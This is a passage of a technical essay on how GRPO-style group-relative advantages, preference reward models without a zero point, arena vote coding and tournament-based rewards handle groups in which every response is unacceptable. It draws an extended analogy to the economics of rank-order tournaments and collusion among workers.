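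The same formula gives a better result when the choice is between one harmful response and a refusal with a higher score. GRPO with groups of two then settles at 96% refusals, even if the reference policy refuses only once in a thousand attempts. If the reference policy never refuses, the final policy never does either. So the objective favors the acceptable option, but the formula describes the end of training, and a policy that seldom samples a refusal may not reach that rate in the time available.

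### The case for promoting the least bad response

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA paper on using reinforcement learning during pretraining, gives the clearest defense of reinforcing the best of a bad group. The model writes a short passage of reasoning, called a thought, before it predicts the next token of a document. The reward is the log-probability of the correct token given the thought, minus the log-probability that a slightly older copy of the model assigns to that token without a thought. A thought that makes the prediction worse gets a negative reward, and sometimes every thought in a group gets one.

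The paper argues that the least bad thought should get a positive advantage even when every thought is unacceptable. The group-relative update is an unbiased step toward higher expected reward, and moving probability from worse thoughts to less bad ones raises expected reward. In one example, four equally likely thoughts have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. Their advantages, with the leave-one-out correction, are −0.33, −0.07, +0.07 and +0.33. One update raises the probability of the best thought from 25% to 29% and the expected reward from −0.550 to −0.528.

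This much is right, and it also applies to moving probability from harmful response A to the milder B, provided that the rewards rank them correctly. The claim that the least bad option then becomes good is harder to support. In the second and third rounds of the example, the best thought's reward rises to −0.10 and then to +0.05, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues assume these values rather than deriving them from the update. If the original rewards stayed fixed, the expected reward could never exceed −0.30.

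A rise is at least possible in their setting, because the reward measures how well the model itself uses the thought, and the model changes as it trains. But a safety judge scores the text, so a response B that scores −0.9 today will still score −0.9 after a thousand updates. Training can only change how likely the policy is to write it.

The argument also rests on an idealized update, the replicator dynamic, in which an option's probability grows in proportion to its reward minus the average. Under that rule, the refusal's probability in the three-option example would grow from the first step and soon dominate. The ordinary softmax gradient has an extra factor of the option's own probability, so the refusal becomes rarer for a time and stays rare for much longer.

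### When a lesser failure leads toward success

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, deliberately rank failed attempts so that mathematics training can learn from groups in which every answer is wrong. A judge model uses a reference solution to find the first mistake in each attempt. If an attempt has five steps and the first mistake is in the fourth, it scores 3/5, which a formula converts into a reward below the 1 that a correct answer earns. Failed attempts now have different rewards, so GRPO reinforces those that stayed correct for longer.

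To explain why this should help, Chen, Li and colleagues analyze a problem with two steps and three possible answers. One answer gets both steps right, one gets only the first right, and one gets both wrong. The ordinary rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the stepwise rewards are 1, 1/2 and 0. Assuming the judge locates errors perfectly, they prove that the policy learns faster with the stepwise rewards. In experiments on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the method improved average performance over GRPO, mainly in the early and middle stages of training, when all-wrong groups are common. The gains varied by benchmark and depended on how informative the failures were.

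Partial credit works in the two-step problem because a half-right answer contains part of the solution. In a group of two, with one half-right answer and one entirely wrong answer, the update makes the correct first step more likely, and every correct answer needs that step. The update also reinforces the half-right answer's mistaken second step. The gain outweighs this loss whenever the policy gets the first step wrong more than a quarter of the time, so partial credit helps most when the early steps are the obstacle.

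The same test gives a different answer for many harmful prompts. If A and B both begin by agreeing to help and then give instructions, but B leaves out a dangerous detail, they differ in that detail. A refusal would differ from both in its first few words. The advantages in the group add up to zero, so apart from adjustments for length, the opening words that all the responses share get no net push. The update changes which instructions the policy gives after agreeing, but leaves its tendency to agree about the same.

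Other harmful responses share openings or content with acceptable ones. For example, a response might open with a warning before it complies, or replace most of the instructions with general safety information. If the judge scores these responses higher, reinforcing them can move the model toward acceptable answers by making the shared parts more likely. Engineers can check whether this is happening by sampling many responses to the same prompts at intervals during training and counting the acceptable ones. A rising average reward is not enough evidence, because in the three-option example, moving all of A's probability to B would raise the average from −0.958 to −0.898 without making a refusal more likely.

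Stopping a run early also has different consequences for mathematics and safety. A half-solved mathematics problem does no harm during training, and ending the run early only leaves the model worse at mathematics. If a safety run ends while B has 98% of the probability, the model will give B to nearly everyone who asks.

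## Reward scores that have no zero point

In the examples so far, a score below zero meant that the response was unacceptable. Many reward models have no such threshold. They learn from people's choices between two responses, which show which response the person preferred, but not whether either was acceptable. Their scores therefore lack an absolute level even before GRPO subtracts the group's average.

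### What a choice between two responses can teach

Most reward models of this kind rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the network until the annotators' actual choices are as probable as possible. For a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r, it minimizes the loss

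−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

Now add some number c(x) to the reward of every response to the prompt:

(r(x, y_c) + c(x)) − (r(x, y_r) + c(x)) = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r).

Adding the same number c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x doesn't change the predicted probabilities or the loss, because the number cancels. Rewards of −2 and −1 fit the data as well as rewards of 3 and 4, and c(x) can be different for every prompt. More comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't determine c(x), since it cancels in each of them too. In statistical terms, the data identify the rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

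A trained network still outputs some number, whose level depends on the network's starting parameters and on how the network generalizes from one prompt to another. That level might track quality, but the loss does not require it to.

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response doesn't give reward scores a zero point. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark the preferred response as slightly better, better or much better. They tried one loss that requires a wider reward gap for stronger preferences and another that gives those pairs more weight. Both losses still use only the difference between the two rewards, and an annotator can mark a bad response as "much better" than a terrible one.

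Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also has no zero point for its rewards. As Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *DPO Unchained*, DPO treats the reward as the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the loss compares two responses.

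The arbitrary constant in a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores doesn't affect GRPO, because subtracting the group average removes it. But it matters if engineers set a minimum acceptable reward. If they discard every group whose best reward is below zero, for example, they could drop good groups on one prompt and keep harmful ones on another, because the constant can differ between prompts.

The usual tests of reward models would not reveal the problem. RewardBench, which Wang and colleagues used, has 2,985 tasks, each with a better and a worse response. It measures how often the model scores the better one higher. Its safety tasks compare a refusal with a compliant answer to an unsafe request. Adding a different random constant to the rewards for each prompt would leave every RewardBench score unchanged.

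### Votes that reject both responses

Annotators can report that both responses are bad if the form lets them. Wang and colleagues included the option "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless. They gave no option for two equally good responses because they wanted annotators to look hard for differences. They recorded the "neither" answers as −100 and then excluded them. Fewer than 10% of the samples ended up with fewer than three usable annotations because annotators had either skipped the task or rejected both responses.

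The Bradley-Terry model leaves no room to abstain because its loss needs a winner and, as Zhou and colleagues point out, its two choice probabilities must add up to one. They develop a theory of choice that allows abstention, but their annotator abstains because the two options are hard to compare, not because both are unacceptable. A form that offers one answer for both reasons would not recover the missing standard of acceptability either.

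On Chatbot Arena, a public site now called Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". In *Human level representation?*, a discussion ehalit opened on the leaderboard's page, a commenter quotes code that gives each model half a win for either a tie or a "both are bad" vote. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces code from an Arena notebook that also groups the two votes together.

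The quoted code uses the Elo rating system, which comes from chess. If one model has a rating of 1200 and the other 1000, the first model's expected share of the points is 76%. With a step size of 4, a "both are bad" vote moves about one rating point from the higher-rated model to the lower-rated one, so the lower-rated model's rating goes up even though the user judged both answers to be bad.

Arena may have changed this since, because LMArena, the company behind the site, has replaced the old code with an open-source package called Arena-Rank. Neither the package's announcement nor Arena's *FAQ* covers "both are bad" votes. Other systems count them differently. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a collection of 128,287 comparisons, codes mutual rejection as 0, the same as a loss. In NVIDIA's *Arena*, a voting tool for outputs such as video captions, a "both bad" vote lowers both models'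 ratings. The same vote can raise a model's rating in one system and lower it in another, so anyone who trains or evaluates on arena votes should check the coding first.

NVIDIA's rule keeps some of the complaint, but a rating also depends on the opponents, so it still provides no pass mark. The number itself doesn't provide one either, because Arena multiplies its Bradley-Terry scores by 400 and adds 1000 to make them look like chess ratings. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call this step "purely cosmetic" in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

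In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of arena votes, 30–40% of which were draws. Leaving draws out of the rating updates made the ratings slightly better at predicting later votes, by 0.5% to 3% depending on the rating system. Draws were 37% more likely on queries that a language model had rated very easy, while the closeness of the two models' ratings made little difference. A draw therefore seems to reflect the query more than equal ability. But the study uses a single category for draws, so its results don't separate easy queries that both models answered well from hard ones that both got wrong.

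Some arenas deliberately leave out a "both bad" option. In *Add "both bad" option*, ChuckMcSneed asked for one on Judge Arena, a site that compares models as judges. A staff member at Atla, which runs the site, replied that A, B and "tie" already cover every case, and that adding "both bad" would lead to "both good" and "both mediocre". The three options do cover every *relative* outcome. But another user reported that two judges would give 4 or 5 out of 5 to a response worth 2, and that no vote could penalize them both.

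### A reward measured against rejection

In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025), the annotator sees one or more responses and can choose an outside option, which is to reject them all. The method trains on these rejections instead of deleting them. Its mathematics comes from the economist Daniel McFadden's work on discrete choice.

Each option has an underlying value plus some random noise, and the annotator picks the option with the highest total. Let Rᵢ be the value of response i minus the value of rejecting everything. If the noise is independent across options and follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, then

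P(choose i) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)) and P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)).

The 1 in each denominator is exp(0), because rejection has a reward of zero by definition. The two pairs of rewards that Bradley-Terry data couldn't tell apart now lead to very different choices:

| Rewards | Choose first | Choose second | Reject both | Second response's share of the non-rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
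| −2 and −1 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 73% |
| 3 and 4 | 27% | 72% | 1% | 73% |

Ordinary preference data contain only the last column. The rejection rate supplies the level, since dividing one formula by the other gives

Rᵢ = log P(choose i) − log P(reject all).

A positive reward therefore means that annotators choose the response more often than they reject every option. If they saw that response alone, more than half would accept it, so Rho and Lee count a response as acceptable if R > 0 and unacceptable if R < 0.

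This zero point is the annotators' own standard, and it can vary from prompt to prompt. Rho and Lee intend this variation, because people tolerate more imperfection in a creative answer than in a factual one. It also creates a safety problem, because a harmful answer will get a positive reward if annotators find it acceptable. The outside option only records the annotators' standard, so somebody still has to decide what they should reject.

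The zero point also moves if engineers rebalance the data. If they discard half the rejections to correct an apparent imbalance, every learned reward rises by log 2, or about 0.69, and a response with a true reward of −0.5 looks acceptable. Rho and Lee advise leaving the proportions alone and treating a high rejection rate as a sign that the policy needs work. Wang and colleagues made an extreme version of the same error by deleting all the rejections, which left the learned rewards with no zero point.

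The assumption of independent noise matters for groups sampled from one policy. A response with R = −1 has a 73% chance of rejection when shown alone. According to the formula, annotators who see eight such responses reject the whole set only 25% of the time, because each response has an independent chance of being acceptable. That is plausible for eight different answers, but not for eight paraphrases of the same harmful one. Rho and Lee accept the assumption as an approximation and note that closely related options would need a richer model.

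### The best of N bad responses

The reward was tested in best-of-N sampling, which uses a reward model without training the policy further. The software draws N responses, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. If all N are bad, ordinary best-of-N returns the least bad one.

More samples can make this worse in one respect, because reward models make errors and every extra bad response is another chance for an undeserved high score. If 2% of bad responses score above zero by mistake, the best-scoring of 32 bad responses scores above zero 48% of the time.

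In a small experiment, Rho and Lee trained a 270-million-parameter model on the IMDB dataset to write positive film reviews, then gave it the openings of negative reviews to continue. They treated a separate sentiment classifier's scores, which ranged from −1 to +1, as the true quality and counted anything below zero as unacceptable. Instead of using human annotators, they simulated each choice by adding Gumbel noise to the scores of two continuations and to the outside option's score of zero, then picking the highest. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

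The reward model endorsed 104 unacceptable responses with one response per prompt and 210 with the best of 32. Its approval became less informative as the number of samples grew. The doubling doesn't mean that users would have received twice as many bad reviews, because average true quality rose over the same range.

Rho and Lee call their remedy the alignment guardrail. It raises the threshold as the number of samples grows. They collect reward scores on hard prompts, where the policy rarely produces a response that the reward model accepts. They set the threshold for N samples so that, on those prompts, the best of N exceeds it about as often as a single response exceeds zero. In the main test, the software drew 16 responses and stopped if the best scored above 0.599. Otherwise, it drew 16 more and required 0.748. If nothing passed, it could decline to answer.

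| | Best of 32 | Two rounds of 16, threshold zero | Two rounds of 16, guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, endorsed | 1,539 | 1,510 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable, endorsed | 210 | 225 | 63 |
| Acceptable, not endorsed | 74 | 73 | 548 |
| Unacceptable, not endorsed | 177 | 192 | 336 |

The guardrail cut false endorsements by 70%, from 210 to 63. (Rho and Lee describe a test set of 1,000 prompts, although each column adds up to 2,000.) A threshold of zero saved 22% of the time by stopping early but did not improve reliability, so the gain came from the higher threshold. But recall, the share of acceptable responses that the reward model endorsed, fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. The guardrail left 44% of the cases without an endorsed answer, although most of those had an acceptable one available.

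The simulation also favors the method, because the artificial annotators follow exactly the noise model that the reward assumes. The comparison uses the same reward model throughout, so it leaves out an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a threshold tuned on labeled examples. That model might have done as well, particularly because the task applies one standard, positive sentiment, to every prompt. The outside option should matter more when the free constant varies from one prompt to the next.

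Best-of-N keeps the zero point because it applies the threshold directly to the scores. If engineers used the same scores as rewards in GRPO, subtracting the group average would remove the zero point again.

### Rewards built from rankings

Some developers deliberately use rewards that don't measure absolute quality. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method for training models to write long research reports, for which no program can check the answer. The policy writes eight responses to each query, and a language model judge compares them in small sets, using a rubric written for that query. Winners get a point and go on to the next round. The software can reshuffle the responses and repeat the tournament several times. It then rescales the total points so that the best response in the group gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0.

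A single knockout tournament among eight takes seven comparisons. The champion gets three points, the runner-up two, the losing semifinalists one each and the other four none. After rescaling, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33 and four zeros. Leaving aside a small extra reward for correct formatting, GRPO turns them into these advantages:

| Result | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|
| Champion | +2.02 |
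| Runner-up | +1.07 |
| Losing semifinalists | +0.12 |
| First-round losers | −0.83 |

A knockout tournament compares the eight reports only with each other, so eight excellent reports and eight useless ones produce the same set of scores. Eight failures would tie under a pass-or-fail checker, but a knockout always has a winner, so the update always reinforces at least one report, even if all eight are useless.

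It also makes the reward curve uninformative. A single knockout tournament always awards seven points, so the group's average reward stays at 7/24, or about 0.29, throughout training. With repeated tournaments the average can change, but it depends on how consistently the same responses win, not on how good they are. Yang and colleagues warn that the reward curve "cannot be used as a reliable convergence indicator", and they judge progress by testing the model on a separate benchmark.

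They accept this because judges often rank responses more reliably than they score them. To score a long report, a judge has to combine several criteria into one number that means the same thing across queries and throughout training. Sibling responses often get nearly the same score, and GRPO then magnifies whatever noise separates them. Scores on easy criteria, such as style, can also reach their maximum before scores on harder ones do. GRPO only requires a judgment of which sibling is better, which a judge can make by comparing them directly.

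A 7-billion-parameter model was trained with each kind of reward and tested on Deep Research Bench, a set of open-ended research tasks. The results give this argument some support.

| Reward | After first epoch | After second epoch |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per response (GRPO) | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Rubric-item scores (GRPO) | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Rubric-item scores (GDPO) | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
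| Best tournament setting | 52.28 | 55.09 |

The model scored 32.13 before this training, so training on the single overall score had produced no gain by the end of the second epoch. The best of ten tournament settings finished 4.4 points above the strongest alternative, but four of the ten finished below GDPO, a variant of GRPO designed for several rewards at once. Each result comes from one training run, and the same judge model supplied both the training rewards and these benchmark scores. GDPO's result also suggests that rubric scores were weak partly because of how the software combined them.

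### What absolute scores offer in return

Rubric scores can show that all eight responses failed. Engineers can set a threshold on the scores, follow their average during training and find the prompts on which the policy never reaches the threshold. None of that is possible with tournament points. How useful this is depends on whether the judge ranks responses in the right order and whether it scores them at the right level. A judge that rates every response two points too high will rank them perfectly and still pass responses that should fail.

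Reward models trained on absolute ratings can rank responses well. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each response for helpfulness and other qualities on five-point scales before choosing a winner, so the team could train reward models on both kinds of data for the same responses. A model that predicted the helpfulness rating scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for a standard Bradley-Terry model and 92.7 for the best version trained from scratch that used preference strength. On the safety tasks, it scored 94.6 and the standard model scored 90.5. The top overall score, 94.1, came from a model trained first on the ratings and then on the preferences. The second stage fits only the differences between scores, so it doesn't constrain them to stay on the original rating scale.

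Agreement between annotators was also similar for the two formats. Wang and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings and 0.878 for the preferences, though the preference figure was only 0.489 before the team removed outlying annotations and samples without a clear winner.

Preferences capture finer differences than ratings do. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

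These figures come from trained human annotators, and RewardBench tests only the order of the responses, so neither shows that a language model judging with a rubric puts the pass mark in the right place. Engineers can check this by having people label a sample of responses as acceptable or unacceptable, then counting how many unacceptable ones the judge passes. The sample should include prompts on which every response is bad, because a judge that compares responses with typical ones is most likely to be too lenient there.

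## Tournaments: why a fixed set of prizes cannot punish everyone

A knockout among eight research reports awards seven points in total, whether the reports are excellent or useless. An employer who divides a fixed set of prizes by rank has the same problem, which economists have studied since the early 1980s. They found a good reason for an employer to accept it, but that reason doesn't apply to training.

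### Pay by rank

In the economics of incentives, a principal, such as an employer, hires agents who choose how hard to work and would rather work less for the same pay. The principal can't see their effort, only their output, which also depends on luck. It can motivate them with a piece rate, which is a set payment for each unit of output, or with a fixed standard, which gives a higher payment if output is above a threshold and a lower one if it is below. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, compared both with a tournament, in which two workers compete for a large prize W₁ and a small prize W₂. The worker with the higher output gets the large prize, however narrow the margin.

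Worker i's output is

qᵢ = eᵢ + uᵢ + z,

where eᵢ is effort, uᵢ is luck that affects only that worker, and z is a common shock, such as a recession or a harsh supervisor, that affects both workers equally. (Lazear and Rosen begin without z and add it later.) The workers are equally able, and they choose their effort before they know how lucky they will be.

Worker 1 wins if q₁ > q₂. The common shock is on both sides of this inequality, so it cancels and leaves

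e₁ − e₂ > u₂ − u₁.

Let g be the probability density of the luck difference u₂ − u₁. A little extra effort by worker 1 raises the chance of winning at the rate g(e₁ − e₂), and so raises expected pay at the rate (W₁ − W₂) · g(e₁ − e₂). Worker 1 adds effort until this gain equals the marginal cost of effort, C′(e₁). Worker 2 does the same. Because the two have the same costs, they choose the same effort e, and the condition becomes

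C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) · g(0).

The density at zero measures how often the contest is so close that a little more effort would change the winner. When luck matters more, close contests are rarer, and the employer needs a wider gap between the prizes to get the same effort.

For example, suppose a unit of output is worth $100, effort e costs a worker e²/2 dollars, and each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 units. The best effort is 100, where one more unit of effort costs $100 and adds $100 of output. A prize gap of about $17,700 leads workers to choose this effort. Competition between employers pushes the average prize up to the value of a worker's expected output, which is $10,000, so the prizes are about $18,900 and $1,100. A piece rate of $100 per unit or a fixed standard with suitable payments leads to the same effort. Lazear and Rosen proved that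 all three schemes are equally efficient if workers care only about their average earnings.

Only the gap between the prizes affects effort. Adding $1,000 to both would leave effort unchanged, much as adding a constant to every reward leaves the expected policy update unchanged. The level of the prizes affects only whether the workers take part.

### When everyone's output falls

Suppose both workers produce 60 units less than usual, either because of a bad year (z = −60) or because both cut their effort from 100 to 40. In either case, each still has an even chance of winning, and the employer still pays out $20,000. The table compares this with the other two schemes. Under the fixed standard, a worker gets about $16,300 for producing 100 units or more and $3,700 for producing less.

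| Scheme | Expected pay, usual output | Expected pay, 60 units less | Each worker's gain if both cut effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | $10,000 | $4,000 | −$1,800 |
| Fixed standard | $10,000 | $5,200 | −$600 |
| Tournament | $10,000 | $10,000 | +$4,200 |

The last column includes the $4,200 that each worker saves by making less effort. Under the piece rate and the fixed standard, each worker loses more than this in pay, so both are worse off if they cut effort together. In the tournament, they lose no pay and keep the whole saving.

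The tournament also protects workers' pay in a bad year, for the same reason. Prizes that depend only on the difference between two outputs don't change when something moves both outputs equally, whether or not the workers are to blame. This protection is worth more when common shocks are larger. Green and Stokey showed in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (1982) that when there are no common shocks, the best individual contracts do better than tournaments for risk-averse workers.

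### Why an employer might commit to a prize fund

A piece rate gives the employer a reason to lie if only the employer can measure output. In the example, reporting 40 units instead of 100 saves $6,000 per worker. A fixed standard has the same weakness, since the employer can save money by reporting that nobody reached it. Workers who expect this have little reason to make an effort. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a survey of this literature, mentions law firms as a place where employers often manipulate discretionary bonuses.

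Paying by rank removes the employer's temptation to understate workers' output. Once the employer has promised $20,000 in prizes, claiming that both workers did badly saves nothing. A dishonest employer could still give the large prize to a friend, but the total bill would be the same. Malcomson argues in *Work Incentives, Hierarchy, and Internal Labor Markets* (1986, a reprint of a 1984 article) that pay by rank can therefore motivate workers even when they can't verify the employer's measure of their output. He connects this to ordinary features of large firms, such as promotion from within and wages attached to the job rather than the person.

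The commitment comes from the fixed total, and it doesn't require prizes for rank. Ishiguro and Yasuda (2018), in *Moral Hazard and Target Budgets*, study an employer who must pay out the same budget whatever the workers produce. In one of their schemes, workers get a piece rate plus an equal share of whatever remains of the budget after all the piece rates. If N workers share a budget B and all have the same piece rate b, then worker i's wage is

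wᵢ = b·qᵢ + (B − b·Σqⱼ)/N = B/N + b·(qᵢ − q̄),

where q̄ is the workers' average output. With B = 0 and b = 1, this is the Dr. GRPO advantage, with output in place of reward. An extra unit of output earns its producer only b·(1 − 1/N), because it also reduces the remainder that everyone shares. With two workers, the employer therefore needs a piece rate of $200 to give each an incentive of $100 per unit. Ishiguro and Yasuda prove that if at least two workers are risk neutral, fixing the budget costs the employer nothing.

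An employer could keep the commitment and still punish everyone by destroying part of the fund. For example, it could promise to spend $20,000 in every case but burn half of it if both workers do badly. The employer would still save nothing by lying, and the workers would now lose money if both slacked. Economists have studied such schemes for a single worker, where there is no colleague to receive the money instead. Ishiguro and Yasuda find that burning money is never the best choice in their model, but their model assumes that each worker responds to the incentives individually.

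### Joint slack

A prize fund that protects workers from a dishonest employer also gives them a reason to slack off together. *The Trouble with Tournaments* (Dye, 1984) includes among its four objections to tournaments that contestants can collude to reduce their effort. Lazear and Rosen had ruled this out by assuming that contestants don't communicate or collude.

The workers' situation is a prisoner's dilemma. If both cut their effort to 40 in the example, each nets $9,200 after the cost of effort instead of $5,000. But if one stays at 40, the other does best by raising effort to about 83, which wins the large prize 73% of the time and nets about $1,400 more than staying at 40 would. Workers who decide separately will therefore both return to an effort of 100, although both would prefer that they stay at 40. Fleckinger and colleagues find the same pattern in a scheme that gives a bonus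 only to a worker who succeeds while the other fails.

The workers need some way to hold each other to the agreement. They might agree to split the two prizes equally, so that each gets $10,000 regardless of who wins and neither has any reason to work. They only need to observe the result, not each other's effort. Workers who meet every day can manage without such a contract, because anyone who breaks the agreement can expect the others to stop cooperating.

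The standard theory assumes that agents play the equilibrium the principal intended, in which each chooses the best effort given what the others do. *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents* (Mookherjee, 1984) uses this assumption to work out when tournaments are the best scheme, and ends by discussing the assumption's problems. Joint slack is a serious problem because the agents can all see an alternative that is better for them than the intended equilibrium.

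### The same structure in a group of responses

Most terms of the model have a counterpart in group-relative training.

| Tournament | Group-relative training |
|---|---|
| Principal | The developer, acting through the training software |
| Contestants | The G responses in a group |
| Effort | How well the policy tends to respond, given its current parameters |
| Individual luck | Random differences between samples |
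| Common shock | The difficulty of the prompt, or a judge's severity toward all responses to it |
| Output | Reward |
| Prize | Advantage |
| Prize fund | The sum of the advantages, which is always zero |

A shared fault, such as a habit of complying with a certain kind of harmful request, belongs in the effort row because it comes from the policy and training ought to correct it. A hard prompt belongs in the row for common shocks. But both lower the group's average reward, and subtracting that average removes both. The resulting advantages therefore can't be used to distinguish a shared fault from a hard prompt, just as the employer couldn't distinguish slack from a bad year.

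*U-type versus J-type tournaments* (Kräkel, 2001) distinguishes two ways an employer can set prizes. In a U-type tournament, the employer sets each prize in advance, while in a J-type tournament, the employer sets only the total and divides it according to relative performance. Dr. GRPO works like a J-type tournament, since a response that wins by more gets a larger advantage. GRPO with two responses is U-type, with prizes of +1 and −1 unless the rewards tie. In larger groups, GRPO falls between the two types. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages add up to G, the group size, whenever the rewards differ, so it fixes the spread of the prizes but not each prize.

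The analogy with tournaments has limits. The responses in a group are not rivals, because all eight come from one policy, and reinforcing the best one changes how that policy produces every response in the next group. The policy also gains nothing from joint slack. Workers in the example gain $4,200 each from their agreement, whereas eight equally bad responses get advantages of zero and save the policy no effort. The economic theory therefore shows only that comparing responses puts no pressure on misconduct they already share. It doesn't predict that a policy will drift toward shared misconduct to escape the comparison.

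That misconduct is also easier to sustain than an agreement among workers, since it requires no communication, trust or side payments. A policy that nearly always complies with some harmful request will usually do so in all eight responses, because the same parameters generate all of them. A worker can also break an agreement at any time and win the large prize. A refusal would easily win in a group of harmful responses, but the policy has to sample one first.

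The policy has no counterpart to a worker's risk aversion or decision to quit. Risk aversion is one of the main reasons employers might want to filter out common shocks, but a policy has no income to insure. Noise in the advantages matters in training because it makes the updates less reliable. In the economic model, the level of the prizes has some effect because workers leave if the prizes are too low. Competition also ties the prize fund to expected output, so employers who came to expect slack would offer smaller prizes. Training has neither mechanism, and the advantages add up to zero however long the bad behavior continues.

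The commitment argument doesn't carry over to GRPO, because a reward program saves no money by scoring every response badly, and training doesn't depend on trust. Advantages aren't money, so no budget prevents the software from making all eight negative. Their fixed total is a by-product of using the group's average as a baseline, which takes little compute. GRPO therefore shares the tournament's inability to punish everyone but lacks the benefit that Malcomson identified, though it can still filter out common shocks.

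### When GRPO becomes a real tournament

With ordinary rewards, an update without the division by the standard deviation follows, on average, the gradient of expected reward. The policy isn't learning to beat its own responses, even though the advantages in each group add up to zero. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, posted in November 2026, Gao, Shi and colleagues prove that the objective becomes a zero-sum tournament when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group.

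Let own(y) be the reward that response y can expect for itself, and let ext(y) be the total reward that its siblings can expect when y is in the group. The expected update gives y the credit

own(y) + α · ext(y).

The gradient of the group's average reward has α = 1, plain REINFORCE has α = 0, and RLOO and GRPO without the division have α = −1/(G − 1). With this negative α, each response is in effect competing for the payoff

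reward − average reward of its siblings,

and these payoffs add up to zero. Larger groups bring α closer to zero but never make it positive.

Ordinarily, a checker or judge scores each response separately, so y has no effect on its siblings' rewards. The term ext(y) is then the same for every y, and a constant does not affect the expected update. All three values of α therefore give expected updates in the same direction, so the result does not change this case.

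The change is easiest to see in a group of two. To test whether a model can reproduce the spread of human opinion, Gao and colleagues used survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA and had a 9-billion-parameter model answer each one as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The reward for an answer is twice the share of people there who gave it, minus 1 if the other response in the group gives the same answer. If 60% of people chose A and 40% chose B, the possible groups are:

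| Group | Rewards | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 |
| B and B | −0.2 and −0.2 | 0 and 0 |
| A and B | 1.2 and 0.8 | +0.2 and −0.2 |

The penalty for repetition always applies to both responses, so it cancels. Only mixed groups change the policy. A always wins in those groups, and training continues until the policy answers only A. Its average reward is then 0.2, while a policy that matched the survey would earn 0.52. The tournament thus moves the policy away from the highest average of the reward it uses.

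The trained model behaved this way. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its samples gave the same answer. This collapse more than doubled its error against the survey results. Dividing by the standard deviation made almost no difference. With groups of four or eight, the squared error was 0.18, only slightly better than before training. Gao and colleagues' corrected method, Team-GRPO, uses α = 1 and reduced the error to less than half of that at all three group sizes.

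A negative α does no harm when the reward is a win rate within the group, as it is in some setups where a language model judge compares responses. The win rates in a group always have the same total, so their average is the same for every policy and its gradient is zero. Team-GRPO would on average learn nothing from such rewards. GRPO does learn from them, but only which responses beat others in the group.

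Team-GRPO corrects the credit a response gets for its effect on the group, but it doesn't supply an absolute standard. With ordinary rewards, its advantages equal RLOO's, so eight harmful responses with equal scores still get advantages of zero.

Economists often recommend collective pay where agents might collude, because it ties everyone's income to the whole team's result. A developer could similarly subtract 1 from every reward in a group that contains no acceptable response. This has no effect under GRPO, because the penalty lowers every reward and the group's average equally. Team-GRPO gives each response G times the change it causes in the group's average reward. In an all-unacceptable group, removing any one response still leaves no acceptable response, so the penalty again pushes none of them down. In a group of eight with exactly one acceptable response, removing that response would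 trigger the penalty, so it gets an extra credit of 8 and the other seven get none. Even with the correct credit, then, the collective penalty only increases the reward for a rare acceptable response.

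## Filtering out shared difficulty versus keeping a standard

Comparing responses to the same prompt keeps the prompt's difficulty from dominating the update, much as comparing workers with one another protects their pay from a bad year. Economists have worked out how much weight an employer should give to colleagues' results when setting a worker's pay, and researchers have since derived the same formula for training. The formula assumes that whatever lowers everyone's results is outside their control. This is often true when every response fails a hard mathematics problem, but seldom when every response is harmful.

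### When colleagues' results are worth using

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) showed that comparing agents is useful only for the information it provides, and that competition has no value in itself. An employer benefits from tying a worker's pay to colleagues' results only if those results reveal something about the conditions they all worked under. Otherwise, the comparison only adds the colleagues' luck to the worker's own.

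This follows from the informativeness principle, which Holmström and Steven Shavell each published in 1979. An employer who already sees a worker's output should base pay on a second signal if and only if that signal adds information about what the worker did. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) illustrates the principle with burglary insurance. Suppose precautions make a break-in less likely but have no effect on how much the burglar takes. The insurer should charge the customer a fixed deductible after any break-in and cover the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss gives no information about the customer's precautions.

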